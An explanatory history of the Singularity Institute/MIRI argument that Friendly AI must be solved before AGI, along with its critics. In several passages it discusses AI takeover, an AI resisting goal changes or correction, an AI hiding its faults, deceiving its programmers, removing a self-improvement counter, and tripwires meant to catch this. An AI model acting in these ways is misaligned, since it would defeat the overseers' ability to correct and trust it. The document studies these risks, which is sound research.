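# The Singularity Institute's claim that Friendly AI must be solved before AGI is built

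## "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and what it did and did not claim

The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It is best known for claiming that people must work out how to make Friendly AI before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the tasks humans can. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably acts for human benefit, however capable it becomes.

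People have interpreted the claim that Friendly AI must be solved before AGI is built in at least three ways. Some take it as advice to start safety work early, since it may take a long time and nobody can hurry it at the end. Others take it to mean that a project should not build AGI until it has solved the problem, whatever its rivals do. Still others think it means that nobody in the world should build AGI until the problem is solved. A laboratory racing towards AGI can follow the advice to start early by hiring a safety team, but it would have to stop to follow the worldwide rule.

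The institute seems never to have given the thesis a fixed wording. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became one of its critics, wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, found no clear argument for the thesis, and had to construct one himself. The nearest thing to a slogan is a recent statement by MIRI, as the institute is now called, that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" (alignment is the later name for giving an AI the goals its makers intend). That rule would apply worldwide. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the institute's first long treatment of the subject, argued against any such rule.

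### An institute founded to speed AI up

According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky had announced *The Plan to Singularity*, which gave 2010 as the target date. (The Singularity, in his usage, begins when minds smarter than human ones first exist.) The plan was originally to start an AI industry through open-source development. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute was founded, he dropped this in favour of a "seed AI" that a private team would design.

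A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly, so that each round of improvement makes it better at the next. If the rounds come fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, in which the AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to correct mistakes along the way.

Yudkowsky took time off from a paper on AI design to write *Creating Friendly AI*, which he expected to be a small companion piece. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced the public draft, under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001, with a blurb from Goertzel calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. The book predates MIRI's turn towards alignment, which MIRI dates to about 2003. When he wrote it, Yudkowsky was already working seriously on the problem of benevolence,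 but he still expected to lead the team that would build the seed AI.

### Friendliness without constraint

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers every more advanced AI, so a designer may not rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false. Those safeguards fail as soon as the AI outgrows them. The designer also should not count on controlling it by force.

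Yudkowsky defended his conservative assumptions with an analogy from engineering. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He thought Friendly AI called for the designer's kind of caution, so he assumed a hard takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology, and no chance to shut it down. The first version to pass the human level would therefore have to contain no unrecoverable error. He also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely case, not just the worst one.

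Without constraints on the AI, safety depends on what it is trying to do. The FAQ in *Creating Friendly AI* includes the question of how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goals, and Yudkowsky's answer begins "You don't!" He compares the AI to Gandhi, who was able to become evil but whose own philosophy made this undesirable. Likewise, a Friendly AI should be able to rewrite its source code to become evil, but its own goals should make this undesirable.

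Yudkowsky's central design idea was that an AI should treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about something outside itself, what Friendliness really is. The AI would treat what its programmers tell it as evidence and weigh it by Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new information), much as it would weigh a sensor reading. Because a correction would improve its estimate, the AI would have a reason to seek correction. If the programmers instead gave the AI a goal that was correct by definition, any later attempt to change the goal would count as a loss by that goal's own standard, and an AI capable of resisting would have a reason to resist.

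Yudkowsky called this arrangement external reference semantics, and thought programmers could add it to any existing AI with explicitly stated goals. He also explained that it would not be enough, because a superintelligence that can predict everything its programmers would say learns nothing from hearing them say it, and because evidence about the content of a goal cannot repair a fault in how the goal system is built. Two further layers were meant to address these problems. In the first, the AI learns the reasons behind its programmers' moral statements, so that it can notice when they have made a mistake by their own standards. In the second, it treats its own architecture as the product of a fallible process, which may need fixing too. This was only a design, and the institute had not begun to write code for its AI.

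### When Friendliness has to be in place

*Creating Friendly AI* does claim that any work on Friendliness must be done before the AI passes the human level. Yudkowsky wrote that an unFriendly AI beyond that level would probably be a total loss for humanity, even if it were locked in a basement with no internet connection and a single text terminal. Computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code make a takeoff possible, and neither is linked to how much Friendliness the system contains.

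"Creating Friendly AI" sets the deadline for Friendliness at the takeoff rather than at the start of building, so its claim is similar to the Institute's thesis but not identical. Yudkowsky expected the work on Friendliness and the building of the AI to proceed together. In part they had to, because nobody can install a layer that lets an AI question its own architecture until the AI knows it has one. He advised commercial projects with a serious chance of passing the human level to add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it, and to include the tenth of the moral content that would achieve nine tenths of the effect.

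Yudkowsky also proposed a stopgap for any self-improving system, however primitive. A program counts the improvements the system makes to itself. For example, if the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day and the count reaches 50,000 without a programmer's approval, self-improvement stops and the programmers get a call. If the count still climbs to 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down. He described this as a makeshift, since an AI that understood its own code might remove the counter as a bug.

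"Creating Friendly AI" also discusses launching an AI that falls short of the ideal. Yudkowsky allowed that this could be right if the remaining risk was small compared with the risk of waiting, which included nanotechnological war, biological war and somebody else's unFriendly AI. A strict rule of "solve it first" would leave no room for weighing these risks.

### The case against waiting and against stopping

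In the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky explains why he thought waiting was dangerous. He argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can stand in for insight, but does not obviously make Friendliness easier, because Friendliness depends on architecture and understanding. As hardware improves, the intelligence needed to create AI gradually falls. If AI is built as soon as the best research team is capable of it, the builders will be exceptionally able people, whom he also considered the most likely to handle Friendliness well. If hardware runs far ahead, any good hacker might manage it, and eventually AI might arise by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after AI first becomes computationally feasible.

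Yudkowsky did not think that working on Friendliness would make a careful team lose the race to build AI. He expected even an all-out project to spend fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude", so differences in funding and talent would matter far more. He presented this figure as a prediction of his theory, and there was no finished AI, Friendly or otherwise, to check it against. The figure estimates the work of implementation, and on the same page he granted that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding, even compared with what AI itself requires.

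Creating Friendly AI made an exception to this estimate for a world with a large surplus of computing power. Teams could then breed AIs by directed evolution instead of designing them, and supplying the moral content would take the most effort. A project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that humanity might survive such a race with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

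Yudkowsky rejected regulation mainly because he did not believe anyone could write a rule that would ensure Friendly AI and that a court could also check. An inspector can confirm that a program has certain features, but not that its programmers were honest with themselves about their reasons. He compared such regulation to a law requiring well-organised code, which would produce code that looks well organised. He expected legislatures to require unbreakable commands in the style of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered worse than useless. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. In a message that the journalist Declan McCullagh circulated as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he said there was a good chance that government would interfere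 and spoil the outcome.

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called in *Wired* magazine for relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology at all. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's "we" because no such agent existed. Before believing that humanity could give up AI, he wanted to see it give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computers would still improve everywhere, and AI would come within reach of the states that had not complied, then of factions, then of a lone hacker. The teams that carried on would be those least likely to care about Friendliness.

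Yudkowsky judged that trying hard to build Friendly AI was safer than not trying or waiting. He considered it the smaller risk, partly because a successful Friendly AI would help with all the other existential risks, especially nanotechnology. He wrote that people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of escaping altogether, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk, even though the first option carries a total risk of about 86%.

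*Creating Friendly AI* fully supports the early-start advice. It supports only a weaker form of the own-project rule, in which Friendliness is developed alongside the AI but must be ready before takeoff, and it rejects the worldwide rule. It already contains the alarming premises, including a hard takeoff and a single chance to get it right, but it does not call for a stop because it holds that Friendliness is a modest share of the work and that nobody can stop AI anyway. Anyone who gave up the first of these judgements but kept the second would have to expect careless projects to win. Yudkowsky later turned against his early outlook, writing in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he took up Friendly AI he had not emotionally believed in the possibility of failure.

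### Hibbard's critique and the institute's reply

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized the reliance on trusting researchers. He argued that the values of the most powerful AIs would come from whoever paid for them. These AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks, and their owners would be corporations seeking profit or governments seeking political or military power. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government and a regulatory agency, could force these owners to build AI for everyone's benefit.

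His other main complaint was that the institute's guidelines did not define "valid", "good" or "mistaken", the words an AI was supposed to apply to its own goals. The programmers or the AI would decide what they meant, so an organisation could define them as it liked. He added that the full definition of Friendliness did not help, because only an AI that was already superintelligent could work it out.

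Yudkowsky (2003) replied for the institute within a day, on the mailing lists where Hibbard had posted. He conceded the point about definitions, calling the theory "confessedly incomplete" and saying that it would have to be defined in terms of physical things, sensory inputs and computations the AI could perform. He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. A company that tried to build a profit-seeking superintelligence would not end up ruling anyone, he argued, because it would not understand the problem well enough to get what it asked for. He also argued that no one could enforce Friendliness on unwilling builders, since even willing ones would struggle to understand the method.

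That reply deals with a hard takeoff better than with a slow one. If AIs gain power gradually under their owners' control, the conflict of interest Hibbard raised is real, and Yudkowsky more or less conceded that he would then dismiss the matter as ordinary politics. Yudkowsky had also come to think the problem was harder. In 2001 he had written that there was not much to be done compared with everything general intelligence requires. In the reply, he called a workable model of Friendly AI "very hard" and said he knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them.

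Hibbard replied on 11 May that governments regulate nuclear plants even though it isn't simple, and that unsafe AI was certain without democratic control. Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. On 29 May Hibbard produced a draft that would require any learning machine above a set computing power, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial value, as measured by a program trained to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Inspectors would review designs, powerful chips would not run in large clusters without a certificate, and treaties would cover the military.

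Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hibbard quoted the next day, that an AI could satisfy this rule by drugging people or by filling space with quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins. The rule would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace us. Hibbard had argued earlier that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop simple measures of happiness into a model of long-term human happiness. But a better model of the world only helps an AI achieve the goal it already has, and the mannequins would still satisfy that goal. The objection does not affect the other half of the draft, because limits on computing power, certified chips and treaties do not depend on how well anyone has defined happiness. MIRI itself now advocates an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

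Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited Yudkowsky's newer theory with removing the undefined terms. He still faulted it for discounting the politics that would come before the Singularity.

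## Why the institute came to say that Friendliness must come first, 2002 to 2013

Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008, he describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluding that they would have killed everyone, including him, if anyone had built them. He never had any code to run, but he took no comfort from that because he had fully intended to write it.

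He concluded, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He had previously given careful reasons for accepting some risk of a basic mistake, but he now thought that good reasons for stepping on a landmine would not stop it from going off. He had also been measuring himself against rival projects, but he came to see the problem as pass or fail, so that even the best project in the world could fail and kill everyone. He stopped planning to write code. In a comment under the post, he said that his past failures had kept him from writing any so far and had led him to work on theory and prepare for someone else to take over from him.

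This is a recollection from six years later, but it fits the more pessimistic tone of his reply to Hibbard in May 2003.

A weakness of the landmine comparison is that it treats standing still as safe. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that waiting was dangerous too, and the dangers he named had not gone away. The rule makes sense only if going ahead without a full understanding is so likely to be fatal that almost any delay is better. Much of what the institute wrote over the next decade can be read as an argument that the risk is that high.

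### What a solution would have to contain

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. Programmers must keep the AI's goal fixed while it rewrites itself, choose something good for it to do, and find a way of specifying goals that does not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. He thought the last was the hardest. For example, an AI rewarded whenever a user presses a button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

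Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's proposal for what the AI should do. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A would give him what he asked for, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to get box B. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Where they were too chaotic to predict, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This arrangement was only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

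Yudkowsky thought the technical problems were more urgent than this, because a designer's intentions make no difference to the outcome until somebody solves those problems. He compared arguing about it now to planning the victory party before the revolution. He also thought that destroying humanity was much easier than making a Friendly AI. A team could destroy humanity by tinkering until something worked, by using directed evolution, or by giving an AI a stable goal that did not mean what they thought. Faster computers would make all of this easier, but he now wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendliness. In 2001 he had said only that it did not obviously help.

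He expected the disaster to come from well-meaning people. When asked about terrorists writing an AI, he said he would worry first about brilliant young university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who were far more likely to write one first.

### The argument for the order

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. It came out in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and warns near the start that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". MIRI's 2013 post *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* comes closest to setting out the whole argument in one place. Together, these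 two texts and the 2004 paper give six premises.

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. MIRI calls this the orthogonality thesis: a mind can combine great intelligence with almost any set of preferences, including a wish for as many paperclips as possible. The claim is about which minds are possible, so it does not tell us which one a given team would end up with.

2. Most goals conflict with human survival. Whether an AI wants paperclips or a galaxy full of happy people, it needs matter and energy. An AI can be a threat without disliking anybody, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". MIRI adds that an AI could be built to care about people for their own sake, which is why the problem has a solution at all.

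3. Value is fragile. Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. MIRI gives the example of an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less easily bored, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one best experience with tiny variations. The 2004 paper makes the point with a sum. Suppose that human values have 245 components and the programmers copy ten of them into an AI. Even if the copies are good, the AI will ignore the other 235 whenever they get in the way.

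4. Takeoff may be too fast for correction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace this idea to a 1965 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good. MIRI expects the AI to reach very high levels before it runs out of quick gains, such as better algorithms or bought or stolen server time.

5. Nobody can add Friendliness to a finished design. In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky wrote that the most powerful AI techniques of the day were basically incompatible with what Friendly AI required. He compared this to the Y2K bug, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not foreseen later needs. His nightmare was a set of mature, public techniques that together make an unFriendly AI and cannot make a Friendly one without redoing three decades of work.

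6. The theory will take years. MIRI said in 2013 that it could not describe how to get stable self-improvement, or an AI that works out human values for itself, even with infinite computing power. It concluded that the work should start as early as possible, because basic research is often slow.

The fifth premise became the one most closely associated with the chapter. According to the encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook cites Yudkowsky for the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the AI will keep changing.

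The history of the third premise includes a dispute with Hibbard. The chapter criticised his plan for an AI that values human happiness, and he objected. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his mistake.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion needs the first premise because, if intelligence brought good goals with it, as the institute's founders assumed in 2000, there would be no problem to solve. It also needs the second because, if most goals were harmless to people, an AI with the wrong goals would do little harm beyond wasting money.

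The argument also needs something like the fourth premise. If people could correct a powerful AI after switching it on, they could learn from their mistakes, as engineers usually do. Rapid improvement could take away that chance, but an AI that improved over ten years could also escape correction if it hid its faults or resisted being changed. So evidence against a hard takeoff, an idea the institute's critics disputed, weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

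The fifth premise moves the deadline for solving Friendliness from takeoff to before building begins. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected a team to develop Friendliness and the AI side by side. If a team could build most of an AGI, pause below the human level and then put the right goals in, it would still have to solve Friendliness before takeoff, but it could start building straight away. Someone who accepts the other five premises but rejects this one holds roughly the position of *Creating Friendly AI*.

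The fragility of human values affects how exact the solution has to be. If those values were robust, a rough copy might be good enough, but the AI would still need it in time. The sixth premise affects only how long the wait would be. If the theory took a month, it would still have to come first, but nobody would much mind waiting. Because it may take decades, a project that waits for it gives its rivals a long head start, and the six premises don't include a claim that the rivals will wait too.

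### A billion self-modifications

Much of the case for the fifth premise depends on what happens when an AI rewrites itself many times. MIRI says that the rest of the AI must meet a higher standard of cleanness for its goals to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". Yudkowsky gave the reasoning in January 2013, in a comment on Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a sympathetic but critical LessWrong forum post about the institute.

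Suppose the AI makes N modifications, each with an independent chance p of damaging its goals. The probability that none of them does any damage is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For a billion modifications, this gives the following probabilities:

| Chance of damage at each modification | Chance that the goals survive a billion modifications |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10^−6) | e^(−1000), effectively zero |
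| 1 in a billion (10^−9) | about 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion (10^−10) | about 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^−11) | about 99% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent in most kinds of engineering, but here it means certain failure. No amount of testing could establish a rate of one in 100 billion, so Yudkowsky wanted to avoid having a separate risk at each step. Because a computer chip is highly predictable, he thought an AI might be able to use exact methods, something like mathematical proof, to check that each new version kept the old goals. The risk would then lie mostly in the checking method, since a sound method would stay sound through a billion checks. He claimed that an AI without such a method was certain to fail, but not that an AI with one would be completely safe.

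The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that p stays the same. An AI that is getting smarter might also get better at preserving its goals. If the chance of damage started at 1% and halved with every modification, the total risk would be at most about 2%, however many modifications the AI made. MIRI partly accepts this, saying that any AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly will tend to do so. But it worries that the intelligence explosion could begin with a cruder system, for example one that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms and never reaches that stage with its goals intact.

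It also assumes that nobody repairs the damage later. With a billion modifications and a raw error rate of one in a million, repairs would have to catch all but one error in 100,000 to bring the chance of survival up to 99%. That would be hard for human inspectors during a takeoff lasting hours. The difficulty is less relevant to a laboratory that trains a new model every few months and tests each one before using it, because it takes few steps and can go back to an earlier model. The figure of a billion also seems to be an illustration, since neither text derives it. With a thousand modifications, an error rate of one in 100,000 would be low enough for the same 99% chance of survival.

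In 2004 Yudkowsky described keeping a goal stable through self-modification as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and the easiest of his three problems. By 2013 stable self-improvement was one of the two main items on the institute's list of things it did not know how to do. His estimate of the difficulty of goal stability, the subject of the calculation, therefore kept rising well after 2002.

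### The objection that the careful project loses

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's position to be that an extremely robust solution to Friendliness should be worked out before a powerful AGI is built. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a team that worked on Friendliness first would be unlikely to finish its AGI first, and its work would then be unlikely to affect the future. He preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, even if that only reduced the chance of it killing us from almost certain to probable.

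Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in speeding up a plan unless you know it leads to a good outcome. If a project means to launch an AGI only once it knows the AGI is Friendly, leaving out the Friendliness does not get it to its goal any sooner. Legg answered that it might not be hard to provide a better outcome than rivals would, since most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. Nesov conceded that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success would count as a design for Friendly AI, though a poor one, and that people should use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. He accepted Legg's way of comparing risks but doubted that anyone proposing a shortcut had real grounds for claiming a 1% chance.

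Yudkowsky was less accommodating. He replied that "Do the right thing" was the AI itself, not a module, and that the problem would not get easier just because time was short. That is true, but it doesn't answer Legg, who had not said the problem would get easier. Carl Shulman, who later worked with the institute as a visiting fellow, was more careful in the same thread. He wrote that cutting back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival is not wrong in principle, but goes wrong when people apply the argument in a biased way.

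Fox and Sotala quantified the objection in 2013. They described the institute's plan as developing a perfect theory and then using it to build an AGI before anyone else, and they saw no reason to think the institute would be ahead in building one. People at the institute had told Fox that research on Friendliness would settle basic design questions and so give it a decisive lead. Fox and Sotala doubted this, since even a perfect theory would need messy compromises to run on a real computer, and a proof of Friendliness might contain a mistake. They thought a team willing to use whatever worked would probably build AGI first, so someone should be developing imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs. They said they would rather have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety than a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety (0.16 against 0.10 when multiplied).

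Yudkowsky answered that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working but that he knew had none. He thought people who settled for such ideas would never look closely enough to find this out. He advised them to solve a smaller part of the problem in a way they could know was right.

If Yudkowsky is right about the 40%, pure theory becomes the better choice. On Fox and Sotala's other figures, the imperfect approach is better only if its real safety level is above 25%, so anyone who thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that such measures are worthless should prefer pure theory. But the figures are all invented, and Yudkowsky's main evidence was his own judgement of other people's proposals, backed by an argument about self-modification that holds only under the assumptions above. Fox and Sotala had anticipated this kind of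 confidence, remarking that an intuitive 99% usually means about 70%. They also wanted both kinds of work to proceed in parallel, and the only strong objection in Yudkowsky's reply was that the institute had few people.

He did allow a limited role for imperfect measures such as tripwires, which he described later in the same thread. These would suspend an AI as soon as it began looking for ways to deceive its programmers. He thought they were useful for showing a team that its whole approach was unsafe while the team could still abandon it. He expected most teams to patch the fault and carry on, which he regarded as suicide.

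The institute accepted that careful projects start at a disadvantage. MIRI wrote that, if things were left to take their course, sloppier projects would have a lead too big for "casual altruism" to make up. In 2001 Yudkowsky had not expected the work on Friendliness to decide the race. The institute now called the extra difficulty large but bounded, so a team could overcome it with a lot of work and cleverness. It still did not propose to stop anyone. Its main concern was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and stopping "bad" actors would not fix that. It wanted a Friendly AI project with some advantage over its competitors, and thought that gathering the smartest researchers might matter more than having giant supercomputers.

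MIRI had already changed its own work to match. In April 2013, after a planning process with more than 20 outside advisers, it announced that it would do less public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority (MIRI, 2013). The plan was to solve the problem and win the race, which depended on a small nonprofit getting ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky no longer proposes this. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, says that it doesn't matter who wins a race to superintelligence, because everyone would die, and that stopping might not be very hard.

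## The critiques by Goertzel, Hanson and Karnofsky

Before the institute settled on this plan in 2013, three people who knew the organization well had argued at length against parts of its reasoning. Ben Goertzel was building an AGI, the economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky was deciding whether to recommend the institute to donors.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

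In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research. He has said that OpenCog was the only institute research he directed. He gave up the title after the institute dropped the project, but stayed on as an adviser. He wrote his October 2010 essay after supporters of the institute had filled his blog's comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One of them compared going ahead without being 100% sure of safety to committing the Holocaust. IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, also published the essay.

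Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that moving towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He disputed "highly likely", because anyone who believed that should stop building AGI and publishing theories of how to build it. He reconstructed the argument from four premises and thought it made sense for anyone who accepted them.

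| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so he thought them fairly robust. |
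| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and people could do little to stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. | He had no strong sense of the odds, and thought that experiments with early AGIs would reveal what they depend on. |

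His answer on fragility is the weakest of these. People's values have changed a great deal, but everyone who held them had a human brain. The institute worried about a mind that lacked some of those values altogether, and there are no examples of one in history.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, but a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists may revise. Nobody knew how to turn "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about, and he thought people would pass on their values better by interacting with an AGI than by formalising them. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might have kept its goals through repeated self-modification, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AGI on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. Yudkowsky did not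 expect a proof to guarantee safety either, and said in 2012 that an AGI with most of the goals one could prove stable would still kill everyone.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide, knowing much more, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or make an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and block dangerous technologies. He worried more about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He also saw harm in delay, since people die every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure. His plan works only if there is some warning before early AGIs become dangerous. As Goertzel recognised, nobody who expects an artificial toddler to take off can accept this plan, so the dispute over method is largely about takeoff.

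### The institute's answer to Goertzel

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, discussed the essay with Goertzel early the next year. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they agreed that AGI was likely this century and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. Goertzel complained that people at the institute kept giving him a bad argument for a stronger claim. In 2010 Anna Salamon, who worked there, had told a class he was teaching at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a randomly chosen mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking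 goals, then bring it up within society. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

If that is what she said, she gave up the thesis. A risk above zero is a good reason to start safety work early, but it doesn't justify a rule against building AGI until that work is finished. But Goertzel's objection doesn't answer the better argument, the one from fragility, which is about people who aim at good goals and narrowly miss.

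Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute" but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise them.

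He still doubted that intelligence corrects bad goals. He asked Goertzel to imagine a vastly superhuman machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse, and thought it unlikely that the machine would change its mind. Goertzel called the goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. More usefully, he argued that explicit goals may never fully control a real intelligent system, so such a system might drift away from a goal like that. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Drift would also be reassuring only if the new goals were better for people.

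### Hanson's many projects

According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about hard takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and again on stage in June 2011. Hanson expected many projects to share in the progress, so that no single AI would outrun the rest of the economy. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky described Hanson's scenario as one where AIs with all sorts of motives do most of the work and today's legal system still protects people, because AIs that tried to overturn it would risk their own rights. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could enlarge their own brains and redesign their own software, and would gain far more from this than from being faster or more numerous. He thought even a large population of AIs would be dangerous, since they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal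 systems". Hanson replied that economists already had detailed models of products that improve, and that parts of minds would be one more such product. Their disagreement was over how easily those parts would improve.

Yudkowsky also gave a rough argument that an AI improving itself explosively would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential steps or more than 10^19. He reasoned that the range between is a small part of a scale that runs from the shortest physical times to the age of the universe. At two billion steps a second, those limits come to about six days and 160 years. He called this version of the argument naive, and it leaves out most of what is known about how long research and chip-making take.

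### Karnofsky's case against the institute

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had received repeated requests to look at the institute. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Karnofsky, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute. He thought that its work would most likely be irrelevant, and that if it affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

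Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AGI with a formal argument for its Friendliness, and that 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He thought the proof might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, or the AGI might have a faulty picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AGI had already made large changes. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers still make mistakes of this kind after decades of practice. Karnofsky was applying the institute's own premise to its plan. If a small error in an AI's values is enough for catastrophe, so is a small error in the theory behind them, and the institute was proposing to risk the world on an untested theory.

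Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI might fail, but thought that not trying made disaster almost certain. His reply depends on the assumption that somebody will build a powerful agent anyway, which Karnofsky did not accept.

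### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work like Google Maps, and that people should expect this by default because almost all existing software could run that way. A tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to mislead anyone. People could use it to study Friendliness and to test an agent's goals before switching it on, which might make all the earlier theory obsolete. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

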